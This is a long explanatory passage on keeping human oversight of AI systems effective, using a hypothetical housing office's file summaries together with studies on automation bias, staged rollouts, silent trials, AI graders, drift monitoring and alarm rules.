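The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The lights also work only if the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistake. The housing office could base a similar warning on its document count, which doesn't depend on a model's assessment. The office would still have to test the warning on its own staff because, as Microsoft cautions, many remedies for overreliance can backfire.

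### When people and AI complement each other

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though offices often assume they will do better. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between averages in standard deviations. Combinations did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

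In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost entirely new studies. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

People can make fewer errors with an AI's help than without it, yet still make more than the AI alone. In a hypothetical office, caseworkers make serious errors in 2% of files and the AI makes them in 1%. If caseworkers using the AI make serious errors in 1.5% of files, they do better than they did on their own, but the office would have fewer errors if it accepted every AI summary unchecked.

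The newer analysis also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results vary widely between experiments, and the pooled figures mix speed, accuracy and creative quality. These figures summarize what usually happened in experiments, so they can't be used to predict the outcome in a particular office.

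Trials with physicians show a similar gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a language model and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

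A more favourable result comes from lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial, in which the same pathologists worked with and without AI. The odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with AI, and accuracy got worse in only 0.6% of the observations. That figure does not show how often the pathologists caught the AI's mistakes, because it covers all observations, and the AI's advice was probably sound in most of them.

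People and AI complement each other only if they make errors on different cases and somebody knows which of them to trust on each case. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments.

The housing office could divide the work by file. Suppose seven of the system's ten weekly errors are in 50 files with handwriting. If caseworkers read those files without a summary and make serious errors in 2% of them, about one error replaces the seven. The total falls to four a week without anyone having to catch an AI error, compared with ten for the AI alone and 20 for caseworkers alone.

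### When review can't keep up

Software companies are learning how human checks hold up when AI multiplies the work to be checked. Their programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the change is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

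By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

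The remaining human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests reviewed with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. An approval without comment doesn't show how long the reviewer spent on the code.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This could mean that much of the earlier review had not been preventing serious problems, which would be an argument for reviewing less. But He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

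The pattern is milder in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

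AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found no evidence that adding AI reviewers eliminates the difficulties with volume.

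If the housing office's files doubled to 2,000 a week and review time stayed at 83 hours, reviewers would have two and a half minutes for each file. The summaries would contain 20 serious errors a week. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, 12 of these would get through instead of the current 2, so doubling the files would multiply the missed errors by six. To prevent this, the office could produce only as many summaries as its reviewers have time to check, even if the queue then shrinks more slowly.

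### Losing the skill to check

A caseworker learns from reading hundreds of files that a doctor's letter can decide a transfer. New staff who read only summaries may never learn what a complete file looks like. Gaube and colleagues describe this as a central dilemma, in which using AI undermines the expertise people need to oversee it.

A 2025 observational study of colonoscopy at several centres, by Budzyń and colleagues, found signs that endoscopists lost skill after exposure to AI. The study compared doctors' work before and after AI arrived without randomly assigning who used it, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the decline. The risk of losing skill also depends on the task. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is a perceptual skill, whereas reading a tenant's file depends more on knowing the rules and what people tend to leave out.

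Such a decline would be hard to see in the office's ordinary figures. If the catch rate slipped from 80% to 60% over two years, missed errors would double from two to four a week, while the reviewers recorded fewer corrections. A manager might think the drop in corrections meant the system had improved.

The office can slow the decline by having caseworkers read some files in full without a summary. At 20 minutes each, 50 files a week would take about 17 hours. The office could also use these files to compare caseworkers' notes with the AI's summaries.

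### Article 14 and the 2026 oversight framework

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers must design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Like the other high-risk duties, Article 14 does not apply before December 2027.

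The article leaves the harder work to those who implement it. It is easy to check that a system has a stop button, but a design document can't show whether a tired caseworker will disagree with a plausible summary. Gaube and colleagues note that regulators and companies lack good methods for testing whether oversight meets the legal requirements.

In their own framework, which grew out of a 2025 seminar, they define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Oversight can have three levels of ambition: a person can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two outperform either alone. The experiments on human-AI combinations suggest that few arrangements reach the third level.

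The framework also divides oversight into three layers. At the real-time layer, a caseworker corrects individual summaries. At the systemic layer, a supervisor notices that most of last month's corrections involved faint scans and has the scanner replaced. At the compliance layer, an officer checks that the office meets its legal and contractual duties, and can demand changes if it does not. The same fault will recur if the caseworker only corrects individual summaries, so she needs a way to report it.

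Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The template helped them find unclear responsibilities, but they did not test whether organisations that use it suffer less harm.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a critic of government algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In a 2022 article that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, he argues that people can't perform the oversight that such policies expect of them, so the policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing them. He proposes making institutional oversight the central safeguard instead.

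The trials of automation bias support his premise. Suppose the housing office tells a court that "a caseworker reviews every summary", and the caseworker catches 40% of the serious errors. The statement is true, but it may persuade the court to accept a system that still lets through six serious errors a week. If a tenant then loses her home, the office can blame the caseworker who signed. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

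Reviewers could form an independent judgement before they see the AI's output. This would not fully solve the problem, since Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when the AI's wrong answer appeared to have a source behind it. But it would leave a record of the reviewer's first opinion, so the office could send every case in which she changed her mind to a colleague who has not seen the AI's summary. Because independent judgement requires reading the file, the office could do this for evictions and a random sample of other files, but not for all 1,000.

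The office could also measure the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, which it can't infer from the corrections alone. Eight corrections in a week could mean that reviewers caught eight of ten errors, or eight of twenty. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that few edits may reflect either an accurate system or careless review.

Reviewers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether AI has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they noticed that it had affected them but apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped.

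The office can measure the catch rate by planting errors. It might take 20 correct summaries, delete a medical letter from some and change a payment date in others, and mix them into the normal work. The planted errors should resemble real ones, and the software should restore the correct summary as soon as the reviewer has finished, before anyone decides the case. Staff should know that the office plants errors and uses the results to improve the check, not to punish anyone.

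If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. The office should also give both reviewers in a pair some of the same planted errors, to learn how often both miss the same one.

Measuring the catch rate answers part of Green's objection, because the office can no longer present a weak check as a strong one. With a catch rate of 40%, the office would have to improve the check, restrict the summaries to less serious decisions or stop using them. The measurement doesn't settle whether a housing office should use AI in evictions at all, and a manager under pressure to shorten the queue is poorly suited to decide that. The office could give the decision to a board that includes tenants' representatives, show the board both the error rate and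 the catch rate, and let it reject the use of AI in evictions.

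## Widening use in stages: silent trials, capped use and gates

The housing office's board can approve summaries in stages, rather than for all 1,000 files a week from the start. The usual sequence is a silent trial (also called shadow mode), supervised use, capped use and then general use.

| Stage | In the housing office | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The system summarises 50 live files a week, and only the test team reads the summaries | Whether the system copes with current files, scanners and software |
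| Supervised use | Two caseworkers use the summaries, and a reviewer checks every one against its file | How caseworkers read, correct and rely on the summaries |
| Capped use | Ten caseworkers use up to 200 summaries a week, and reviewers check some of them | Less common errors, and whether the checks hold up under a normal workload |
| General use | Every caseworker uses the summaries, with no weekly limit | Effects on the whole office, such as the length of the queue and the number of appeals |

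A test on past files can't replace the silent trial, because the office may have changed its scanner, its forms or the software that fetches files since then. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends using the silent phase to check whether the data are available, how long the system takes, how well its stated probabilities match actual outcomes and how many alerts it would produce. A live pilot can then answer questions that depend on users, such as why they override the system and whether it changes their decisions as intended.

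AI agents are harder to try silently. When a repairs agent tries to book a plumber, the trial has to record the booking without making it, so the office can't see how the agent would respond if the plumber cancelled. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that the first live pilot after silent mode include explicit human approval, limited privileges for the agent and a tested fallback.

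### The comparison with drug trials

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) sets out phases for AI that match those for drugs. In phase 0, developers study what users need, check the data and build the model. In phase 1, they tune its performance and test whether people can use it, much as drug researchers look for a safe dose. Phase 2 tests the system with its intended users in medical settings and checks for side effects such as overreliance. Phase 3 is a large trial of whether patients do better, and phase 4 is surveillance after release. Other frameworks number the phases differently, and one in Clinical Leader (2026) puts silent mode in phase 1. Because the numbering varies, a supplier's claim to have "passed phase 2" means little without a description of the test.

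AI systems differ from drugs in two ways that weaken the comparison. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can replace an AI model overnight. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the data or the model may require an adopter to repeat several phases at once. The effect of an AI system also depends on what its users notice, understand and do. Two hospitals can run identical software and get different results because the doctors in one ignore it. Park and colleagues therefore want phase 3 to compare people who have the tool with people who don't, rather than the tool alone with people.

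### A kidney model that failed its silent trial

Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that happens when urine doesn't drain properly. It may go away on its own or need surgery, and finding out which can take years of ultrasounds and sometimes painful tests. Kwong and colleagues, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, had a model that predicted from ultrasound images whether a child would need surgery.

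The team measured the model by its AUC, which Princeton used for confidence scores under the name AUROC. Here, AUC is the chance that the model scores a kidney that needed surgery higher than one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data.

From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients while clinicians, who could not see its predictions, treated them as usual. On 523 kidney scans from 150 children, the AUC fell to 0.50. At the threshold the researchers had chosen, the model predicted that every kidney would need surgery.

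The researchers suspected three causes. The children in the silent trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61. The balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different even after the same processing. The researchers tested these explanations one at a time. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Blanking out the age gave 0.57, and blanking out the side 0.54.

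The remaining possible cause was a difference in the images, since the original ones were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Putting the new images through the same preparation steps did not help, but saving them as JPEGs and loading them again raised the AUC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of data. In a second silent trial, on 711 new scans from 202 children, the AUC was 0.91.

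The first version would have given clinicians a warning about every child. The fault was in how images reached the model, and the test on the original data could not reveal it because all of those images had the same format. A housing office could have the same problem if its post room bought a scanner that compressed letters more than the old one.

The recovery in AUC makes the final model look somewhat better than it would be in use. In the second trial, it caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but correctly cleared only 54% of the others. There were 75 scans of kidneys that needed surgery and 636 of kidneys that didn't, which implies about 365 warnings, of which roughly one in five was right. This may be acceptable when a missed obstruction is the worst error, but the model was partly meant to spare children unnecessary tests.

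### Using a silent trial to choose settings

Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester used a silent trial to decide how to configure an AI system before switching it on. The system looks for up to 124 abnormalities on chest X-rays, and each hospital must choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's findings on 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer to those on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024.

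| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers given priority | Share of all requested X-rays given priority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The trusts' clinicians chose the middle option. Increasing the number of abnormalities from 32 to 41 would have caught 18 more of the 1,282 known cancers but moved about 2,250 more of the requested X-rays up the queue. If too many X-rays have priority, the priority queue becomes as slow as the ordinary one. To make this choice sensibly, a hospital must know how often each abnormality occurs among its own patients.

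The study is weaker as evidence of accuracy. The researchers did not check which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, and assumed that 1% did. A radiologist had already reported an abnormality in every known cancer case, so the study can't show whether the AI finds cancers that radiologists miss. Bramley and colleagues also estimate that 99.95% of the patients without priority had no cancer, but under the same assumption, a system that gave priority to nobody would score 99%. They describe the results as calibration, not independent validation, and two of them worked for the companies that supplied the AI and the imaging platform.

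### How well silent trials are done

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) identified 891 articles and included 75. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against the clinical truth at the site where it ran, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. Relying on an assumed cancer rate, as in Manchester, is an example of skipping that check. The housing office would be doing the same if it compared each summary with the caseworker's earlier note instead of the file. A summary that missed the doctor's letter would then pass if the caseworker had missed it too.

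No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the kidney study, would like silent trials to be mandatory. She leads Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, which is developing guidance and aims for the trials to cover human factors, law and costs as well as accuracy.

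The kidney study is a strong argument for silent trials, but it is one case. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies that met its criteria for evidence on medical AI after development, and few of those monitored a system in live use. There is good evidence that a silent trial can expose a broken system, but much less on whether organisations that run silent trials cause less harm than those that don't.

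### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial can't show how people react to a system's outputs, because the people who would act on them don't see them. For example, caseworkers might read each AI-written summary carefully, accept it out of automation bias or paste it straight into a letter to a tenant. The same error rate would lead to very different numbers of wrong decisions depending on how they responded.

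Live use can also disrupt work that was going well. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an AI for diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet connections made the system reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent trial in the same clinics would probably have detected the poor images and slow connections, but it would not have shown what nurses do with a waiting patient when the system rejects her image.

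Once people act on a prediction, its accuracy also becomes harder to measure. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of an alert that leads doctors to prevent the event it predicted, which makes the model appear less accurate. If the housing office used AI to predict which tenants would fall into arrears and sent them a debt adviser, some would pay on time and those predictions would appear wrong. The silent trial may be the office's last chance to measure the predictions before its own actions affect the results. Summaries have less of this problem, since a reviewer can still compare each one with its file.

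A cap can provide the comparison group the office needs to find out whether the system helps. If only 200 of the week's 1,000 files can have summaries, the office can pick the 200 at random and compare their errors, appeals and waiting times with those of the other 800. If caseworkers choose the files themselves, they may pick the easy ones, which would make the system look better than it is. An organisation with several branches can instead introduce the system in one branch after another, in random order, and compare the branches that have it with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and Park and colleagues include it among their designs for phases 3 and 4.

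### Recidiviz's four phases

Recidiviz, an American nonprofit, builds software for prisons, probation and parole. One of its products transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise and drafts notes from them. A wrong note can affect whether someone gets into a programme, keeps their housing or stays free. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes how the organisation widens use of the product:

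| Phase | Officers testing it | Review by Recidiviz staff | Weekly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1 or 2, with Recidiviz present | Every output, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | Every output, with an AI grader running in parallel | 50 meetings |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10, with full caseloads | 10%, including every flagged output | 200 meetings |
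| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | A statistically meaningful sample, while the AI grades every output | None |

Reviewers sort the notes by the damage an error could do. A BAD note could lead to the wrong official response, for instance by stating that a man uses drugs when he said he doesn't. A PARTIAL note has a significant inaccuracy that causes inconvenience or reduces trust, such as a task assigned to the wrong person. A GOOD note has only the small distortions that a human note-taker might introduce. Before the product moves to the next phase, the rates of BAD and PARTIAL notes must each fall below a limit, and the limits get stricter with each phase.

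The caps limit the harm as well as the workload. If 1% of notes were BAD (an invented figure), phase 1 would produce about one BAD note every five weeks and phase 3 two a week. Recidiviz says the officer who led the meeting must also review and edit the note before it enters the record. The officer's check matters because a Recidiviz reviewer who reads the note two days later may find an error only after someone has acted on it.

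This is all the organisation's own account. Inagaki gives no numerical pass marks, error rates from any phase or results for the people under supervision, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits are demanding or whether the product has ever failed one. The design is still useful to other adopters because it links the number of users, the amount of review and the volume.

### How long each phase takes

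An adopter can work out the length of a phase from its cap. If it wants 300 reviewed cases before it widens use, the phase will take 15 weeks at 20 cases a week or six weeks at 50. By the 3/n rule, 300 cases without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. Even that limit assumes the cases are independent, which is doubtful in phase 1 because all 300 meetings might come from two officers who speak clearly and hold similar conversations.

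Recidiviz's phase 3 allows 200 meetings a week, but the 10% review covers only 20 of them, fewer than in phase 2. Collecting 300 reviewed cases would therefore take 15 weeks again. If the limit for serious errors had by then tightened to 0.1%, the adopter would need 3,000 clean cases, which would take almost three years at 20 a week. Stricter standards are hard to verify with less human review unless the AI grader is dependable or the reviewers temporarily read more.

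The 10% that reviewers read also isn't a random sample, because it includes every flagged output, so it can't by itself give the error rate. Suppose the grader flags 12 of the week's 200 notes. Reviewers read those and eight others, and find two BAD notes, both flagged. Dividing two by the 20 notes they read gives an error rate of 10%, which is too high if flagged notes are more likely to be BAD than unflagged ones. Dividing two by all 200 gives 1%, which is correct only if none of the 180 unread notes is BAD.

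A fair estimate treats flagged and unflagged notes separately. Reviewers count the errors in the flagged notes directly, then choose the other eight notes at random from the unflagged ones and use their error rate to estimate the errors in all 188. Eight notes are too few to show much in one week. Even if all 120 notes sampled over 15 weeks had no errors, the true error rate among unflagged notes could still be as high as 2.5%. In a week with 20 flagged notes, reviewers with a fixed quota of 20 would read no unflagged notes.

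### AI graders

The grader in Recidiviz's process is a second AI that judges the first one's output, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. Inagaki says Recidiviz uses human reviewers' judgements from the early phases to train and validate it. When Recidiviz changes the product, it also uses the grader to compare the old and new versions on the same test. Comparing versions is probably easier than judging one alone, because a grader that is too harsh or too lenient may still rank the two correctly.

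To decide which notes people read, an adopter needs to know what share of seriously flawed (BAD) notes the grader flags and what share of other notes it flags by mistake. Overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor guide. If 1% of notes are BAD, a grader that never flags any agrees with the reviewers on whether a note is BAD 99% of the time, but catches none of the BAD ones. At that rate, with 200 notes a week, a grader that flagged 80% of the BAD notes and 5% of the rest would produce about 11 or 12 flags, of which one or two would be correct.

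Estimating the first figure takes many BAD notes. If 1% of notes are BAD, phase 2 would supply one every two weeks, so collecting just 20 would take 40 weeks. An adopter can speed this up by planting errors in copies of good notes, as the housing office does to measure its reviewers' catch rate. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though.

A grader that checks notes only against the transcript can't detect that the transcription software left out a word such as "don't". A grader built on the same model as the note-writer may also make the same mistakes. Reviewers should therefore check some of the notes the grader approved against the original recordings. Inagaki says that after general release, Recidiviz's staff still read a sample of notes graded GOOD to find what the grader missed.

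### What makes a gate credible

Inagaki describes Recidiviz's gates as standards that the product either meets or doesn't, with no room for judgement. Much of the judgement is in setting the standards, so the adopter has to set them before it sees the results.

The housing office should write down the number of files, the definition of a serious error, the maximum number of errors it will accept and the version of the system it is testing. The version is easy to overlook, but if the supplier changes the system halfway through the office's 300 files, the office will have tested two systems on 150 files each. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, found strict tests of an unchanged model on outside data in only 27 of 150 publications on AI in joint replacement, and 12 of those 27 concerned a single commercial product.

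The office also needs to think about how many errors to accept. A rule of "no serious errors in 300 files" would fail a good system, with a true error rate of 0.2%, 45% of the time by chance. A rule of at most eight errors in 1,500 files would pass that system more than 99% of the time and pass a system with a 1% rate only about 4% of the time. At 50 files a week, the larger review would take 30 weeks instead of six.

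Someone outside the project should decide whether the system has passed. Park and colleagues say that developers should ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. Recidiviz's reviewers have expertise but are not independent, because they work for the organisation that built the product. In the housing office, the manager who bought the system has the same conflict of interest, so an internal auditor could make the decision instead. The auditor should also see how long tenants are waiting, because someone blamed only for errors has an incentive to keep the system at its current stage indefinitely.

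Results by subgroup can reveal a failure that the average hides. In the kidney study, the team broke its results down by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught at least 95% of the kidneys that needed surgery in every group with such kidneys. However, the second trial included only six scans of girls' kidneys that needed surgery. The model caught all six, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. The housing office might likewise have too few files from tenants who write in another language, and it would then have to collect more or leave those files outside the envelope.

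The owner of the gate also needs the power to stop the rollout. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes that each stage end with an explicit decision to expand, revise or stop. The housing office can't really stop if its contract commits it to paying for 1,000 summaries a week from the third month, or if it has already let its temporary caseworkers go. It should sign for each later stage only after the system has passed the gate before it.

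### How gates fail

People more often loosen a gate by arguing that an error wasn't serious than by openly raising the limit from zero errors to two. Suppose the office finds one misdated payment in 300 summaries, and the project team asks to count it as minor because the caseworker noticed it. The office's definition counts such errors as serious whether or not anyone notices them, so agreeing would change the standard while leaving the written limit unchanged. Reviewers can guard against this by classifying errors before they know the total, and by sending disputed cases to someone who doesn't know whether the system is about to pass.

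Repeated tries weaken a gate even when every test is run honestly. A system with a true serious-error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 files without a serious error. If the office lets it try ten times, with new files each time, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Trying again after a real repair is reasonable, and the kidney team did it properly by collecting new scans. But the office should ask for a larger sample after each attempt and keep a record of them all, so that the board sees the failures as well as the pass.

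A fixed deadline can end a test before reviewers have checked enough cases. Suppose a manager has promised to launch in ten weeks, and the cap is 20 files a week. By the deadline, reviewers have checked 200 files and found no serious errors, a result compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5% instead of the planned 1%. The manager can truthfully report that no serious errors were found, and few boards will delay a launch to check another 100 files. A better plan sets the length of a stage by the number of cases it needs, and doesn't widen the system's use until those cases have been checked. If the delay harms tenants too much, the office can hire more reviewers and raise the cap, which shortens the stage without lowering the standard.

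### Rolling back

A system that has passed a gate can get worse, so the adopter needs criteria for going back as well as forward. At Recidiviz, a sustained rise in errors returns the product to the previous phase, and Inagaki says that this can happen even after full release. Requiring a sustained rise matters because errors vary from week to week by chance. Suppose reviewers read 50 summaries a week and the true rate of serious errors stays at 1%. They will find two or more serious errors in about 9% of weeks, so a rule of going back after any such week would send a stable system back about once every 11 weeks.

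Requiring two such weeks in a row cuts the false alarms to less than 1% but makes the rule slower. If the rate jumped to 5%, the first two weeks would trigger a rollback only about half the time, and roughly five serious errors would occur among the reviewed summaries while the office waited. The office therefore needs a separate rule for single events, in addition to the one for gradual decline. One wrongful eviction, or one summary that mixes two tenants' files, should pause the system the same day, whatever the weekly rate. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* also recommends suspending a system when the inputs it needs are missing.

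Rolling back also requires more staff time. If the office returns from general use to a cap of 200, caseworkers have to read another 800 files a week without a summary. At 20 minutes each, that is about 267 hours, or seven full-time jobs. An office that has already cut those posts will be under great pressure to explain the errors away, so before it lifts the cap, it should decide how it would staff a rollback.

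## Keeping control after adoption

Suppose the housing office's summaries have passed every gate and all its caseworkers now use them. The approval rests on tests of one version of the system, on files from one period, with staff who were new to it. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability is valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the conditions or the system itself that makes earlier test results unreliable.

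### Why approval expires

The inputs can change even if nobody changes the system. If a new rule lets tenants cite mould as a ground for a transfer, more files will contain surveyors' reports, which were rare in the test files. The supplier may also update the model, and the new version may write tidier summaries that leave out enclosures.

Tools and permissions change too. An IT manager might give the system access to a shared mailbox so that it can find missing letters. The system could then put one tenant's email into another tenant's summary, which was impossible when it could open only one case at a time.

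Users' checking habits change even when the software stays the same. In the first month, caseworkers open the scans whenever the document count looks wrong. After half a year without a surprise, fewer of them do, so more errors get through even though the system makes no more than before.

Sometimes the correct answer changes. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2016, international guidelines replaced the older criteria with a definition based on organ dysfunction, and models trained on the old criteria performed erratically against the new definition. Similarly, a court ruling could make a transfer depend on a document that caseworkers used to ignore.

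Not every change does damage. El Arab and colleagues cite a study by Schinkel and colleagues in which a hospital model's performance stayed stable even though the clinical context changed. The office can't tell harmless changes from harmful ones without measuring their effects.

### The control cycle

The measuring and the response to it form a cycle:

1. Record every summary, the documents behind it, the version of the system and the caseworker's corrections, along with the total number of summaries.
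2. Draw a random sample each week, as the system wrote it, before anyone corrects it.
3. Compare the sample with checked truth. A reader goes through the whole file, notes the facts that matter, and only then looks at the summary.
4. Raise an alarm if the errors reach a limit set in advance.
5. Restrict the system or stop it.
6. Find the cause.
7. Repair it.
8. Retest before restoring wider use.

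Step 3 takes the most time. At 20 minutes a file, checking 100 summaries a week takes about 33 hours, or most of a full-time job. If an office skips this step and counts caseworkers' corrections instead, its error count will fall as caseworkers grow careless and miss more errors.

A second check, which takes less work, helps to find the cause. The office can run the same 50 old files through the system every week. If those summaries get worse, the supplier has probably changed something. If they stay good while the live sample gets worse, the new files are the more likely cause.

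*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of an imaginary sepsis model. Three months after launch, the oversight team finds that the model's risk estimates have become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts only for that group and returns them to ordinary care. The team traces the fault to a change in working routines that altered when data reached the model. Engineers recalibrate the model, check it for fairness, run it silently for seven days and put it back into use.

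Restricting one group is sensible when the team knows where the fault is. If the housing office knows only that errors have tripled, it should stop all the summaries that feed into evictions until it knows more. The seven-day retest should also specify how many summaries to check, because by the 3/n rule, 50 summaries without an error would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%.

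AI agents act as well as write, so their actions have to be checked beforehand. Pan and colleagues recommend routing every message, payment or change to records through a separate gatekeeper that the agent can't disable. The gatekeeper's response should get stronger as the danger increases, from extra logging to a pause, a request for human confirmation, a block or complete isolation.

### Counts and rates

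An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened. Suppose caseworkers report 12 serious errors in the 2,000 summaries the system wrote in March, and 18 in the 4,000 it wrote in June. The error rate fell from 0.6% to 0.45%, although the count alone would suggest that the system was getting worse.

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring an AI agent's exposure in hours of work or calls to outside tools. The right unit depends on how the harm arises. If the office worries about lost doctors' letters, it should divide the number of lost letters by the number of files that contain one. The counts of errors and exposure also have to cover the same period and the same version of the system. Public collections of AI incidents usually lack exposure data, so they can show what kinds of failure occur but not whether one product fails more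 often than another.

### An alarm rule

Suppose serious errors normally occur in 1% of summaries, and the office checks 100 random summaries a week. It will find one error a week on average, but chance alone will produce some weeks with none and some with three. The office decides to raise an alarm when it finds four or more errors in a week.

If the true error rate stays at 1%, four or more errors turn up in about 1.8% of weeks, so the office gets a false alarm roughly once a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the alarm sounds in about 35% of weeks, so the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.35, or just under three weeks. In that time, a system writing 1,000 summaries a week would make about 85 serious errors instead of the usual 28. There is also about an 11% chance that five weeks pass without an alarm.

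The limit could be lower. At three or more errors, the average wait falls to 1.7 weeks, but false alarms come about every 13 weeks. After investigating four false alarms in a year, staff may be slow to react to the next alarm.

The weekly rule is poor at finding small, lasting changes because the count starts again each week. Three errors every week would never set it off. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running score. Each week the office adds the number of errors, subtracts a fixed allowance, and resets the score to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of 1.5 and an alarm at a score of 3, weeks with 2, 3, 1 and 3 errors give scores of 0.5, 2, 1.5 and 3, so the alarm sounds in the fourth week even though no week had four errors.

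| True rate of serious errors | Four or more in a week | CUSUM, allowance 1.5 | CUSUM, allowance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (average weeks between false alarms) | 54 | 54 | 159 |
| 2% (average weeks to an alarm) | 7.1 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| 3% (average weeks to an alarm) | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

With the smaller allowance, CUSUM gives as many false alarms as the weekly rule but detects a doubling of the error rate about ten days sooner. The two methods detect a jump to 3% almost equally fast. Raising the allowance to 2 cuts false alarms to one every three years but makes detection slower than under the weekly rule. No choice of settings removes this trade-off between false alarms and detection speed, though a larger sample eases it. The office has to decide how many wasted investigations it would accept to find a real fault a week earlier.

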